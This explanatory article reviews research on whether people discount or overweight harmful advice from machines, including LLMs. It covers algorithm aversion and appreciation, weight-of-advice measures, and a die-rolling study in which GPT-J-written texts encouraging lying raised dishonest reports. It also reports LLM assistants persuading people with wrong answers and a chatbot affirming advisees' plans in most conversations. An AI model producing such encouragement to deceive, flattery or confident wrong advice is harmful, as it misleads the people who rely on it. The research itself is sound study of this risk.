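# Do people discount or overweight harmful advice when it comes from machines?

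## What it means to discount or overweight a machine's advice

Psychologists and economists who study advice-taking measure how much a recommendation changes a person's decision. Some compare human advisers with machines, including forecasting formulas, robots, and chatbots that run on large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems that learn from text to produce language. When the advice is harmful, the question is whether people are more, less or equally likely to follow it if it comes from a machine rather than a person.

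People *discount* a machine's advice when they follow it less than they would follow the same advice from a person, and *overweight* it when they follow it more. For example, in *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023), participants rolled a die where nobody else could see it and reported the number. Reporting a one earned 50 pence, and each higher number earned 50 pence more, up to £3 for a six. Before reporting, participants read a short text that encouraged them to lie, written by another person for some and by a language model for others.

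### Three kinds of harm

Advice can be harmful because it is factually wrong, because it endangers the person who takes it, or because it is unethical towards others. These categories overlap. For example, a wrong drug dose is both an error and a danger. But they are worth separating because people resist each in a different way.

To discount advice because it is wrong, people first have to detect the error, which is often hard without an outside check. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with LLM assistants, some of which had previously given only wrong answers. Those assistants persuaded participants 21% of the time when participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and 48% of the time when they did not.

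Dangerous advice harms the person who follows it, so people have a selfish reason to be careful with it. Someone who follows it has probably either missed the danger or decided that the adviser knows better, and a machine's reputation for competence could make the second mistake more likely.

People who follow unethical advice may already know that it is wrong. Someone who misreports a die roll knows that it is a lie, and the advice gives them an excuse. Whether a machine's advice can do this depends on whether people can shift blame onto the machine. In Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, 633 evaluators could spend up to 20 of their own points to punish people who had kept money for themselves instead of sharing it with a charity. Evaluators spent an average of 5.41 points when the selfish person had received no advice,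 4.33 when an AI had advised selfishness and 4.35 when a human had. They held human advisers slightly more responsible than AI advisers (37.8 against 35.7 on a scale where 100 means fully responsible). AI advice therefore seems to excuse selfishness nearly as well as human advice does, at least to evaluators who knew what the advice encouraged but had not read it.

### The label and the words

A chatbot differs from a human adviser in two ways that always occur together in ordinary use. People know that it is a machine, and its words differ from those a person would write. The *label effect* is the change in behaviour caused by telling people that the adviser is a machine while the words stay the same. The *content effect* is the change in behaviour caused by differences between what machines and people write, whatever the label.

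Researchers isolate the effect of a label by showing everyone the same text and varying the stated author. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy, with a label naming an expert AI model, a label naming a human policy expert, or no label. Of those who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far the message changed attitudes. However, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this research, reports that an AI label commonly makes the same content less persuasive. In one experiment it covers, people were more willing to act on an LLM's legal advice than on a lawyer's when the source was hidden, but not when it was labeled.

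Measuring the content effect requires the opposite arrangement, in which participants read different texts without being told who wrote them. In one part of the die-rolling experiment, Leib and colleagues told participants only that the author was equally likely to be a person or an algorithm. Honest reports would average 3.5. Participants reported an average of 3.98 without advice, 4.59 after reading a machine's encouragement to lie, and 4.58 after reading a person's. Those who read advice did no better than chance when asked afterwards to guess its author. This is good evidence that the two sets of texts were about equally effective, but the researchers had made them more alike by training their model, the small open-source GPT-J, on the human-written advice and putting both sets through the same quality screening. A current chatbot writing in its own style might do better or worse.

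A crossed design varies author and label together. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, took 50 pieces of relationship advice by people and 50 by the LLM GPT-4, and assigned 641 participants to a human label, an AI label or no label. Participants rated how satisfied they would be with the advice, from 1 to 5. The average ratings were:

| Actual author | Labelled human | No label | Labelled AI |
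|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 3.64 | 3.60 | 3.52 |
| LLM | 4.13 | 4.08 | 3.91 |

The content effect is the difference within a column, where text written by the LLM was rated 0.39 to 0.49 points higher than text written by a person. The label effect is the difference within a row, where labelling the adviser as a machine lowered the rating by 0.12 points when a person wrote the text and by 0.22 when the LLM did. In a second experiment with a more conspicuous label, the content effect was 0.59 and the label effect 0.31. Because the two effects work in opposite directions, a comparison of only openly labelled chatbot advice and openly labelled human advice would show the LLM ahead and miss the penalty for the machine label. These ratings were of benign advice that nobody had to act on, and the results may not apply to harmful advice.

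Content can be further divided into substance and style. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) kept the facts, figures and recommendation of each piece of advice constant and rewrote it in the style of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner or an online forum. The 285 participants preferred the planner's style to the AI's on nine of ten ratings, and mostly did so even without labels. They rated the quality of the AI-style text about half a standard deviation higher when it was falsely labelled as an expert's than when it had no label. Participants reported only what they thought of the advice and whether they would rely on it.

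Most everyday encounters combine all of these factors. In an experiment reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a charitable donation with either ChatGPT or another participant. The chatbot wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with 64.5 for the human advisers, and affirmed the advisee's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47%. Such a comparison estimates the combined effect of replacing a human adviser with a chatbot, but it cannot show how much of the result would remain if the advisers were labelled differently.

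Real incidents are even weaker evidence. Leib and colleagues introduce their punishment experiment with the case of an attorney who relied on AI tools and, in October 2024, submitted legal documents containing false information. A judge recommended a $15,000 fine. The case shows that a professional can follow a machine's wrong advice to his own detriment, but not that he overweighted it, because nobody knows what he would have done with the same false information from a junior colleague. Such cases also can't show how often people follow false advice, because courts see the lawyers who filed false documents but not those who received similar output, checked it and discarded it.

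### Measuring how far advice moves people

Following advice is a behavior, and people's opinion of the adviser is a poor measure of it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explicitly distinguishes trust from reliance, noting that trust guides the intention to rely, but people also rely on a system to save time or effort.

For numerical judgements there is a standard measure, the *weight of advice*. The person gives a first estimate, sees the adviser's figure, and gives a final estimate:

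weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a hiker expects a route to take 6 hours. An app recommends allowing 4, and the hiker settles on 5.2. The weight of advice is (5.2 − 6) / (4 − 6) = 0.4, so the hiker moved 40% of the way to the app's figure. If the same recommendation from a local guide would have lowered the estimate to 5 hours, the guide's advice would have a weight of 0.5, and the hiker discounts the app's advice by 0.1 relative to the guide's.

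*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. The label "an AI" also suggests some level of quality, so people may follow the same AI more than "another participant" and less than "an expert". Neither result would be strong evidence about how people treat machines in general.

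This measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate and unstable when the two are close. The forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) therefore excludes cases with small gaps and limits every ratio to the range from 0 to 1. It found weights of 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert. Yes-or-no choices have no such gap to measure, so researchers count how often people follow the advice. In the die-rolling task, researchers cannot tell whether an individual lied, so they compare average reports with those of people who received no advice.

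### Too much compared with what?

The hiker gave the app less weight than the guide, but 0.4 may still have been too much, depending on how good the app's estimates are. "Overweight" can therefore mean giving a machine's advice more weight than the same advice from a human, or more than its accuracy justifies. *Algorithm aversion* (favouring a human adviser) and *algorithm appreciation* (favouring an algorithm) involve the first comparison. *Automation bias*, relying on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself, concerns the aid's errors. Here "discount" and "overweight" refer to the comparison with a human adviser unless the text mentions accuracy.

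A person can give a machine's advice less weight than a human's and still give it far too much. Suppose a person and an adviser give different answers to 100 yes-or-no questions, and the adviser is right on 30 of them, with nothing to show which 30. The person would do best to ignore the adviser and get 70 right. If they instead follow a human with this record on 60 questions, and a machine with the same record on 45, their expected score is 46 with the human and 52 with the machine.

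In Jones and colleagues' data, the measures happen to agree. Participants followed LLM advisers more often than human ones (83% versus 65%), and in a separate experiment without feedback, the assistant whose advice was always wrong still persuaded people about half the time.

Defining "too much" by accuracy takes some care. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes the usual approach, which goes case by case: accepting incorrect advice is over-reliance and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that this can lead to contradictions. They define a person's reliance level as

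γ = Pr(final choice = AI's recommendation | AI's recommendation ≠ person's own)

and say that a person over-relies when γ is higher than it would be for a rational decision-maker with the same information.

Suppose the machine is right in 80 of 100 disagreements, again with no clue as to which. A rational person follows it every time and scores 80. Someone who follows it in 85 cases chosen at random will, on average, accept 17 wrong answers and reject 12 right ones, for a score of 71. Because the wrong answers accepted outnumber the right ones rejected, this person seems to rely on the machine too much, yet they would have scored higher by following it more often. Accepting bad advice once is therefore weak evidence of excessive trust. Frequently accepting advice from an adviser with a bad record is much stronger evidence, provided that people had some way to learn the record.

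### Reading a result of "no significant difference"

Several of these experiments found no significant difference between human and machine advisers, but this does not show that people treat the two alike. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) explains that a significance test assumes there is no difference and measures how surprising the data would be if that were true. Unsurprising data cannot confirm the assumption, because a small or noisy experiment can produce them even when a real difference exists.

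A confidence interval is more informative because it gives the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data. Halsey recommends deciding beforehand on the smallest difference that would matter. If the whole interval lies inside that margin, one may conclude that any difference is negligible. If it includes zero but extends beyond the margin, the question is still open. A "non-significant" result can occur in either case.

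When participants in the die-rolling experiment were not told the source of the advice, machine encouragement to lie raised reports by 0.609 points over no advice (95% interval 0.324 to 0.894). Reports after human encouragement were 0.006 points lower than after machine encouragement (95% interval 0.289 lower to 0.276 higher). Any difference between human and machine advice is therefore probably less than half the size of the machine's effect, but it could still be a quarter of a point, worth about 12 pence a roll.

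The donation experiment of Maier and colleagues is harder to interpret. Out of a possible £97, participants gave £25.8 on average after talking to the chatbot and £28.3 after talking to a person. The reported test statistics imply a 95% interval for the difference from roughly £8 less with the chatbot to £3 more, which is wide relative to an average gift of under £30. A Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, favoured "no difference" by about 5 to 1, which is conventionally considered moderate support. But people who received no advice gave £30.4, not significantly different from either group, so the experiment shows no clear effect of advice that the source could have strengthened or weakened. The chatbot and the human advisers also recommended almost the same gift when they named an amount, averaging £36.7 and £35.9 respectively.

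## Forecasts and estimates: when people shun or prefer an algorithm

Research on advice from machines began with forecasting, where predictions can be checked against outcomes. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared human predictions, such as whether someone would violate parole, with those of statistical formulas, and found that the formulas did better. A later analysis of 136 studies found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Many clinicians did not believe Meehl, and psychologists came to assume that people generally distrust algorithms. Two sets of experiments on this question, published in 2015 and 2019, had seemingly opposite results.

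### Watching an algorithm make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with 2,367 participants. In the first, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They saw eight facts about each of several real former applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how well each had done relative to classmates, as a percentile. A statistical model also predicted the percentiles from the same facts.

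The researchers varied what people saw during 15 practice rounds. Some made forecasts and then learned the true result, some saw the model's forecasts and the true result, some did both, and a control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for the next ten applicants, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. The model's forecasts earned an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for the participants' own.

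People who had watched the model forecast were less likely to bet on it. This also happened when people ranked US states by number of departing airline passengers, a task in which their errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Across the five experiments, 83% of those who saw both forecasters during practice saw the model do better. Even these people chose the model less often than people who had never seen it forecast, and the difference was statistically significant in three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison.

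The size of the effect varied. The reported test statistics imply a correlation of 0.38 between seeing both forecasters and betting on the human in the first experiment, but only 0.12 and 0.15 in the two airline experiments, where the model's lead was larger. Many participants still bet on the model after seeing it forecast. In the larger airline experiment, among participants who thought the model more likely than themselves to get a rank exactly right, 63% bet on it if they had not seen it forecast and 55% if they had.

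Dietvorst and colleagues' explanation is that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person. In their first experiment, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 out of 5 in the control group and 2.49 among participants who had seen only the model's results. Participants' confidence in their own forecasts averaged 2.70 in the control group and 2.47 among those who had seen only their own results. Seeing their own errors had no significant effect on this confidence.

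People's expectations of accuracy complicate this account. In the larger airline experiment, the control group expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states perfectly and themselves to rank 17. The model actually got 6 right, and the participants got 2. People who had seen the model's results expected it to get 15 right, and people who had seen their own results expected to get 8. Expectations of both forecasters fell by about half, so people did learn from human errors. Mistakes may count more against the model partly because people expect so much of it beforehand.

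In most of these experiments, participants chose between the model's forecasts and their own, so vanity could explain the result. The last experiment ruled that out by having 354 people choose between the model and an earlier participant. People were still less likely to choose the model if they had seen it make forecasts.

### The same number under two labels

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) tested how much people use a machine's advice before they know its record. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight. This number was the average guess of 415 earlier participants, and because averaging is a simple algorithm, the researchers could truthfully attribute it either to people or to an algorithm. Since the number was the same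 under both labels, any difference in how far people moved their guesses comes from the label.

The table gives the weight of advice in this experiment and three others of the same kind.

| What participants estimated | Participants | Human label | Algorithm label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man's weight | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| The chart position of pop songs | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| How much someone would like a possible date | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
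| A man's weight, with one other participant as the human adviser | 102 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

People favoured advice labelled as coming from an algorithm every time, even when it concerned romantic attraction. In the last experiment, another 52 people could choose their adviser, and 75% chose the algorithm. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the outcome of the dating experiment. On average, the researchers expected people to favour the human label.

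People can give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's and still give it too little. In a further experiment with 671 participants, the human advice came from one randomly chosen person and the algorithm's advice drew on the estimates of 314 people. To be as accurate as possible, participants should have moved about halfway towards the person's estimate and all the way to the algorithm's. They moved 24% of the way towards the person's estimate and 34% of the way towards the algorithm's, so they underweighted the algorithm's advice by more.

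Logg and colleagues gave four estimation tasks, two of them about geopolitics, to 301 laypeople and 70 US national security professionals. The laypeople again gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people, but the professionals gave little weight to either. The professionals' forecasts were less accurate than those of laypeople who had received the algorithm's advice.

### Why both results can be true

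Dietvorst and colleagues measured how much less willing people are to use an algorithm after seeing it fail. Logg and colleagues measured how willing people are before that. The two findings are compatible. Logg and colleagues point out that even in the 2015 data from Dietvorst and colleagues, participants who had not seen the model's forecasts either preferred the model to the human or were indifferent.

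People's willingness to use an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without giving any information about past performance. Of the participants who chose between the algorithm and another participant, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% of those whose alternative was their own estimate. Some of what looks like distrust of machines is therefore confidence in oneself, which would also make people less likely to take a human's advice.

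Choosing a forecaster also differs from taking advice. Suppose someone moves 45% of the way towards an algorithm's estimate but would move only 30% of the way towards a person's. By this measure they prefer the algorithm, but their final answer is still closer to their own first guess. If they had to bet on either that guess or the algorithm's estimate, they would probably choose their own. So the same opinion of the algorithm can look like appreciation in one experiment and aversion in another. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), fits this reading. It found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly, as people can always do with advice.

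But visible errors do not always put people off. Logg and colleagues cite experiments by Jaap Dijkstra in which participants kept siding with a computerised "expert system" after seeing it err. The 2015 experiments also compared forecasters who gave different forecasts, so they cannot isolate the effect of the label as the 2019 ones do.

### Reviews of the wider evidence

The largest attempt to reconcile the findings is *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis by Qin, Zhou and colleagues that pools 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. The researchers propose that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than a human at the task and see no need for personalisation. MIT Sloan (2025), the business school where one of the researchers works, says people readily turn to AI for stock forecasts but may resist it for skin cancer diagnosis, even if it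 is more accurate.

In the pooled results, people preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations (95% interval 0.17 to 0.37) when both conditions held, and preferred humans by 0.50 (0.37 to 0.63) otherwise. The preference for AI was stronger for physical robots than for software, for attitudes than for behaviour, when each participant saw only one kind of adviser, and in countries with low unemployment. The preference for humans was stronger in countries with high levels of education and internet use.

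These averages conceal a wide spread. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* reports a version of the analysis that divides the tasks at the median on each of the two dimensions:

| Perceived AI capability | Need for personalisation | Average preference for AI | Range expected to contain 80% of new results |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 0.20 | −0.26 to 0.66 |
| High | High | −0.36 | −0.88 to 0.15 |
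| Low | High | −0.40 | −1.15 to 0.35 |
| Low | Low | −0.70 | −1.87 to 0.46 |

Even where the theory predicts appreciation, a new study could easily find aversion. Aversion is also largest where AI seems incapable and personalisation unnecessary, although under the theory people have only one reason to avoid AI there, and two when personalisation is necessary. Removing eight outliers shrinks the gap between these two cases (−0.36 against −0.47). In the theory's favour, the researchers also tried sorting the tasks by how analytical or emotional they were, and none of those combinations significantly predicted appreciation.

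The meta-analysis is a rough guide to how people respond to advice from current chatbots. The newest articles in its list date from 2022, and many of them cover topics such as the fairness of hiring software, the credibility of automated news or service by restaurant robots.

In a second meta-analysis, which the American Marketing Association summarises in *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, people preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it, but showed no significant preference when they only evaluated it. The preference for humans was weaker when the decision felt remote, for instance because it had little personal relevance. The summary's example is a health plan, which people are more likely to adopt if a human recommends it, even though they rate an AI's plan just as highly when they don't have to act on it.

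Both reviews find that AI fares worse when studies measure people's behaviour than when they measure their opinions. But the pattern is not universal. In Festor and colleagues' experiments, participants who rated relationship advice gave it lower ratings when it was labelled as coming from AI, even though none of them had to act on it.

### What this implies for harmful advice

Each of these accounts has implications for harmful advice, though none was developed to explain it. If Dietvorst and colleagues are right, people who have seen a machine make mistakes will discount its wrong advice more than they would discount wrong advice from a person with the same record. This protects them only when they can discover errors quickly, as with a forecast of tomorrow's weather. An error in a pension forecast may take decades to discover.

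Logg and colleagues' results suggest that, until people learn of any errors, they will give more weight to a machine's mistaken advice than to an ordinary person's. Suppose a man weighs 164 pounds, a participant guesses 160, and an adviser wrongly says 200. If the participant weighted the advice as people did in the first experiment, the final estimate would be 172 pounds with advice labeled as human and 178 with advice labeled as coming from an algorithm. The participant's error would grow from 4 pounds to 8 with the human label and to 14 with the algorithm label.

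This calculation assumes that people weight bad advice as they weight good advice. The experiment could not test this because its advice was almost exactly right. One forecast in the experiment with national security professionals was badly wrong, giving a 12% chance to an event that then happened. But the tests of how far people followed the advice pooled that forecast with sounder ones, so it is unclear whether the algorithm label made people follow the error more.

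Qin and colleagues argue that people respond to how capable the AI seems. An unnoticed error does not change that impression, so on this account people would overweight a wrong answer to an impersonal calculation and discount bad advice about their own health or relationships. It is less clear how they would treat unethical advice, but people's reluctance to let machines make moral decisions suggests that they would discount it.

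The distinction between judging and acting leads to a more comforting prediction about dangerous advice. Someone who must take the pill or make the journey is likely to prefer a human's advice, because people do so when they have to act and have a lot at stake. That preference may weaken when the advice would harm a stranger, because the decision could feel remote. This last point is an extrapolation, as the summary describes no experiments on harm to others.

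These predictions can conflict. Suppose a chatbot recommends a bad retirement fund to someone who sees picking funds as an impersonal calculation that AI does well. Qin and colleagues' account predicts that this saver will overweight the recommendation. The other meta-analysis predicts that the saver will discount it, because they must act and their own money is at risk. Most of the evidence behind both predictions comes from sound or harmless advice, so only experiments with harmful advice can show which is right.

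Letting people adjust an algorithm's output can overcome their aversion to a good algorithm, but it may also increase the harm done by a poor one. The literature review in Fu and Hanaki's *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (2024, revised 2026) describes experiments by Tse and colleagues (2024) in which giving people more freedom over the final decision could lead them to over-rely on an algorithm even when it performed poorly.

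### Language models against peers and experts

Recent experiments replace the statistical formula with an LLM, or at least with the label "AI". Fu and Hanaki gave 87 Japanese students 30 news articles, some written by people, some by an early language model and some by both in turn. Participants estimated what percentage of each article a person had written, received advice and estimated again. The advice came from either ChatGPT (using GPT-4, a 2023 model) or another student in the session.

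Students gave ChatGPT's advice a weight of 0.592 and their peers' advice a weight of 0.326. Differences in accuracy hardly explain the gap, since both sources were wrong by about 28 percentage points on average. But students saw real answers from each source, so the experiment measures the combined effect of the label and the content.

ChatGPT's advice improved students' answers more often than peers' advice did when the advice was good, and less often when it was poor. One would expect this if people overweight a machine's advice whether it is right or wrong, and it is some of the most direct evidence here that they do so even when the advice is factually wrong. Fu and Hanaki found that people were more likely to use advice that was far from their first answer, but then moved a smaller share of the way towards it. That would reduce the effect of very large errors and would make the 178-pound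 estimate above too high.

People are less likely to favor an algorithm over an expert than over a peer. In sessions held in 2025, students gave linguists' advice a weight of 0.551, ChatGPT's 0.505 and earlier students' 0.322. The linguists' answers were slightly worse than ChatGPT's, with an average error of about 31 points, although nobody had paid the linguists for accuracy. Participants did not know the linguists' answers were worse and seem to have gone by reputation. In the forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, participants also gave a human expert slightly more weight than an AI.

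The choice of human adviser therefore explains some of the disagreement in this literature. Logg and colleagues compared the algorithm with ordinary participants, whereas studies of medical advice usually compare it with a doctor. Even the preference for algorithms over peers is uncertain. Fu and Hanaki cite numerical estimation experiments by Zheng and colleagues (2025) in which people did not systematically rely on AI more than on peers.

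*Trusting the AI rather than the expert?* (Wunderlich, Reis and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether people respond differently to wrong advice when it is labelled as coming from an AI rather than a human expert. Just before the 2024 Olympics, 273 people estimated each team's chance of winning in 70 football, handball and hockey matches. For most matches, they first saw a probability that supposedly came from an AI or a human expert. The researchers had derived realistic probabilities from betting odds and then shifted them up or down, so that the high and low versions differed by about 15 percentage points.

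Participants' estimates were 4.75 points higher after the high version than after the low one, roughly a third of the difference between the versions. The shift was about 5.4 points with the AI label and 4.1 with the expert label. That gap was not statistically significant, but the 95% interval calculated from the standard error runs from a shift 3.1 points larger with the AI label to one 0.5 points larger with the expert label. If people discounted the AI's skewed forecasts relative to the expert's, they probably did so only slightly, and they may have overweighted them.

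Asked afterwards which source had helped them more, 29% of participants named the expert and 17% the AI. About half said that neither had helped, yet their estimates still shifted by 2.7 points. These answers alone would suggest that participants discounted the AI and that many were not influenced at all. Participants also felt slightly more confident in their estimates after seeing an AI's forecast, by 0.1 on a six-point scale.

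The harm in this experiment was mild. Each forecast was only about seven points from a realistic one, too small a difference for most people to notice, and nobody lost anything by following it. Wunderlich and colleagues suggest that this lack of consequences may have reduced the label's influence.

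## Advice to lie for money

In Leib and colleagues' die-rolling experiment, which used real money, people lied about as much after a machine encouraged them to as after a person did, whether or not they knew which had written the advice. People are reluctant to let machines make moral decisions, but the researchers found no sign that they discount a machine's encouragement to do something unethical.

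### How the experiment worked

The researchers first hired 367 people online to write advice for strangers who would later roll the die. Some writers could earn a £3 bonus if a reader reported the true number, and others if a reader reported a six. The writers had to use at least 50 words and could not mention the bonus. They also had to avoid numbers, because a language model trained on texts full of numbers might have inserted other numbers at random.

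Leib and colleagues then trained GPT-J separately on the honest and the dishonest advice and had it write 302 new texts. They dropped all texts longer than 100 words and drew 100 at random from each of four sets, which were honest and dishonest advice written by people and honest and dishonest advice written by GPT-J. Two coders who did not know about the experimental groups checked that each text made sense, gave clear advice of the intended kind and followed the writing rules. The researchers then picked 20 texts per set from those that passed and scored at least 50 out of 100 on a grammar checker.

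This screening doesn't seem to have favored the machine's advice. The coders passed 79% of the machine's texts, compared with 57% of people's honest texts and 65% of their dishonest ones. Without the screening, the human advice might have been less convincing than the machine's.

The dishonest texts mostly made obvious points. One written by the machine said that nobody would know the difference and that "there's no harm in being a little bit dishonest".

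Another 1,817 people then rolled the die. Everyone received £1.20 for taking part, and a randomly chosen tenth also received the money for the number they reported. One of the nine groups, each with roughly 200 people, read no advice. The other eight covered every combination of honest or dishonest advice, a human or machine author, and a disclosed or undisclosed source. In the undisclosed groups, people knew only that the author was equally likely to be a person or an algorithm. In the disclosed machine groups, people read that an AI algorithm had written the text by predicting the next word, like predictive text on a phone, and that its training had included advice from other participants.

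### What people reported

People who read no advice reported an average of 3.99. The averages for the other eight groups were:

| Source | Author | Advice to be honest | Advice to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed | Machine | 4.01 | 4.60 |
| Undisclosed | Person | 3.93 | 4.59 |
| Disclosed | Machine | 4.07 | 4.62 |
| Disclosed | Person | 3.88 | 4.59 |

The paper's text omits some of the disclosed averages, but they can be calculated from its regression coefficients. Several averages in the preprint are 0.01 lower, apparently because they were cut off after two decimals instead of rounded.

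All nine averages are significantly above 3.5, so some people in every group lied. When a machine encouraged lying, disclosing the source changed reports by 0.02 points (95% interval 0.245 lower to 0.286 higher). Leib and colleagues conclude that telling people that the advice comes from a machine is not enough to protect them from its influence.

That conclusion is well supported, but it does not show that the machine label has no effect. Among people who knew the source, reports were 0.025 points higher after a machine's encouragement to lie than after a person's, which combines the effects of label and content. Among people who did not know the source, the difference was 0.006 points, which reflects content alone. The label effect is therefore about 0.02 points, but with around 200 people per group, the margin of error is about 0.4 points either way. The data are consistent with a label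 effect in either direction of up to two-thirds the size of the 0.61-point effect of the advice itself.

If the two sets of texts were equally persuasive, the disclosed groups alone give a more precise estimate, with a margin of about 0.28 points. That margin is still wide enough to include moderate discounting or overweighting.

In their appendix, Leib and colleagues report that the data favoured, by more than two million to one, a model in which only the type of advice mattered over one that added source, disclosure and all their interactions. But this kind of comparison penalises a model for every unnecessary term, and the larger model had many. The data favoured the simple model over the other combinations of terms by at least ten to one, which is still good evidence that any effect of the source is small compared with the effect of the advice.

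The disclosure also changed people's beliefs less than it might seem. People in the undisclosed groups guessed "AI" about 57% of the time, for human and machine texts alike, so many readers of unlabeled machine advice already suspected a machine. The notice also said that the algorithm had learned from other participants, so readers could have taken its advice as a summary of what people had written.

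### From averages to liars

The averages can't identify individual liars, but they give a rough idea of how many there were. Suppose that a share *s* of people always report a six and everyone else reports honestly, with an average of 3.5. The average report is then

6s + 3.5(1 − s) = 3.5 + 2.5s

An average of 4.5 would imply that s = 0.4, so 40% of people always report a six. A sixth of them would actually have rolled a six, so only a third of all reports would be false.

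By this formula, 20% of people were prepared to lie without advice, and 44% were after a machine encouraged them to. But if 44% had always reported a six, sixes would have made up about 53% of the reports in that group. They made up 32%, compared with 21% without advice. Many people must therefore have told smaller lies, such as reporting a two as a five. Smaller lies raise the average by less, so it takes more liars to produce the same average. The 44% is best read as a rough minimum for the share of people who were prepared to lie.

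When participants were not told whether dishonest advice came from a person or a machine, they reported a six 39% of the time after a person's advice and 32% after a machine's. This is the only hint of a difference between the two sources. A gap this large would arise by chance about one time in six, and the average reports were almost identical, so it is weak evidence that advice from people leads to more lying than advice from machines.

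The 15% in the headline of The European's *AI found to make people 15% more likely to lie, study warns* is the increase in the average report, from 3.99 to 4.60. Honest reports would average 3.5, so the part due to lying is the excess over 3.5, which more than doubled, from 0.49 to 1.10.

### Three predictions

Before the experiment, Leib and colleagues saw reasons to expect each possible outcome. People might follow a person's advice more, because they dislike machines making moral decisions and because another person's opinion is better evidence of what people find acceptable. They might follow a machine's advice more, because a language model is trained on the writing of a vast number of people, so its advice could seem a better guide to what most people think than one stranger's opinion. Or they might follow both equally if they are looking for a justification for lying, since either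 adviser can supply one.

The results fit the prediction of equal influence, but they do not show why the influence was equal. The averages would look the same if people ignored whether a human or a machine wrote the advice, or if a dislike of moral advice from machines cancelled out a belief that machines know what most people think.

A survey after the die roll gives some help. People rated, from 0 to 100, how appropriate, how common and how justifiable it was to report a higher number than one had rolled. Among those who knew the source, the average ratings were:

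| Rating of overreporting | After advice to be honest | After advice to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate | 26 | 34 |
| Common | 67 | 76 |
| Justifiable | 28 | 41 |

If people treated human advice as better evidence of social norms, it should have moved the first two ratings more than machine advice did, but it did not move either significantly more. For the rating of how common lying is, the 95% interval includes differences between human and machine advice of more than six points in either direction, and the whole effect was only nine points. A large difference is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible.

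### Why encouragement to lie worked and appeals to honesty did not

The researchers' explanation is that people follow advice when it suits them. They earn money by following advice to lie, while advice to be honest costs them money.

The writers' bonus may also explain why the advice to lie worked. Those who encouraged lying earned it only if the reader reported a six, which could have made their texts unusually pushy. Leib and colleagues tested this with another 207 writers, who would earn whatever the reader earned, and 793 new readers. They again trained GPT-J on the writers' texts, but this time kept the honest texts as well as the dishonest ones. Of the 20 human texts, 16 encouraged lying, as did 11 of the 20 machine texts. Reports in the four groups averaged between 4.26 and 4.57, all above the 3.99 without advice, although the difference was only marginally significant for the lowest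 group. The unusual bonus was therefore not necessary for the effect.

In these extra groups, people also appeared to overweight a machine's advice when they knew its source, but this could easily be due to chance. The same machine texts led to an average report of 4.26 when the source was undisclosed and 4.56 when people knew that it was a machine. For the human texts, the average fell slightly with disclosure, from 4.57 to 4.47. A gap as large as the one for the machine texts would occur by chance in about one comparison in 25, and the main experiment, which used only dishonest advice, shows no similar gap.

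Honest advice had less room to change reports than advice to lie did. Without advice, reports were only 0.49 points above the honest average, whereas they could have risen by another two points. Across the four groups that read honest advice, reports averaged 0.02 points lower than those of people who read nothing, with a 95% interval from about 0.24 lower to 0.21 higher. A drop of 0.24 points would mean that honest advice had eliminated half of the lying. The experiment therefore shows that honest advice did not eliminate most lying, but it could have missed a smaller, useful effect.

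Some of the appeals were also poor. One machine text warned that the computer could see everything, and one human text claimed that the computer knew the roll, although readers had just learned that they would roll in private. Others appealed to fairness, guilt or the needs of the research. A better argument for honesty might have had more effect, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

### Does advice serve as an excuse?

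If people use advice as an excuse to lie, they might blame the adviser for what they do, or they might take the advice as a sign that lying is acceptable in that situation. The survey responses fit the second explanation better.

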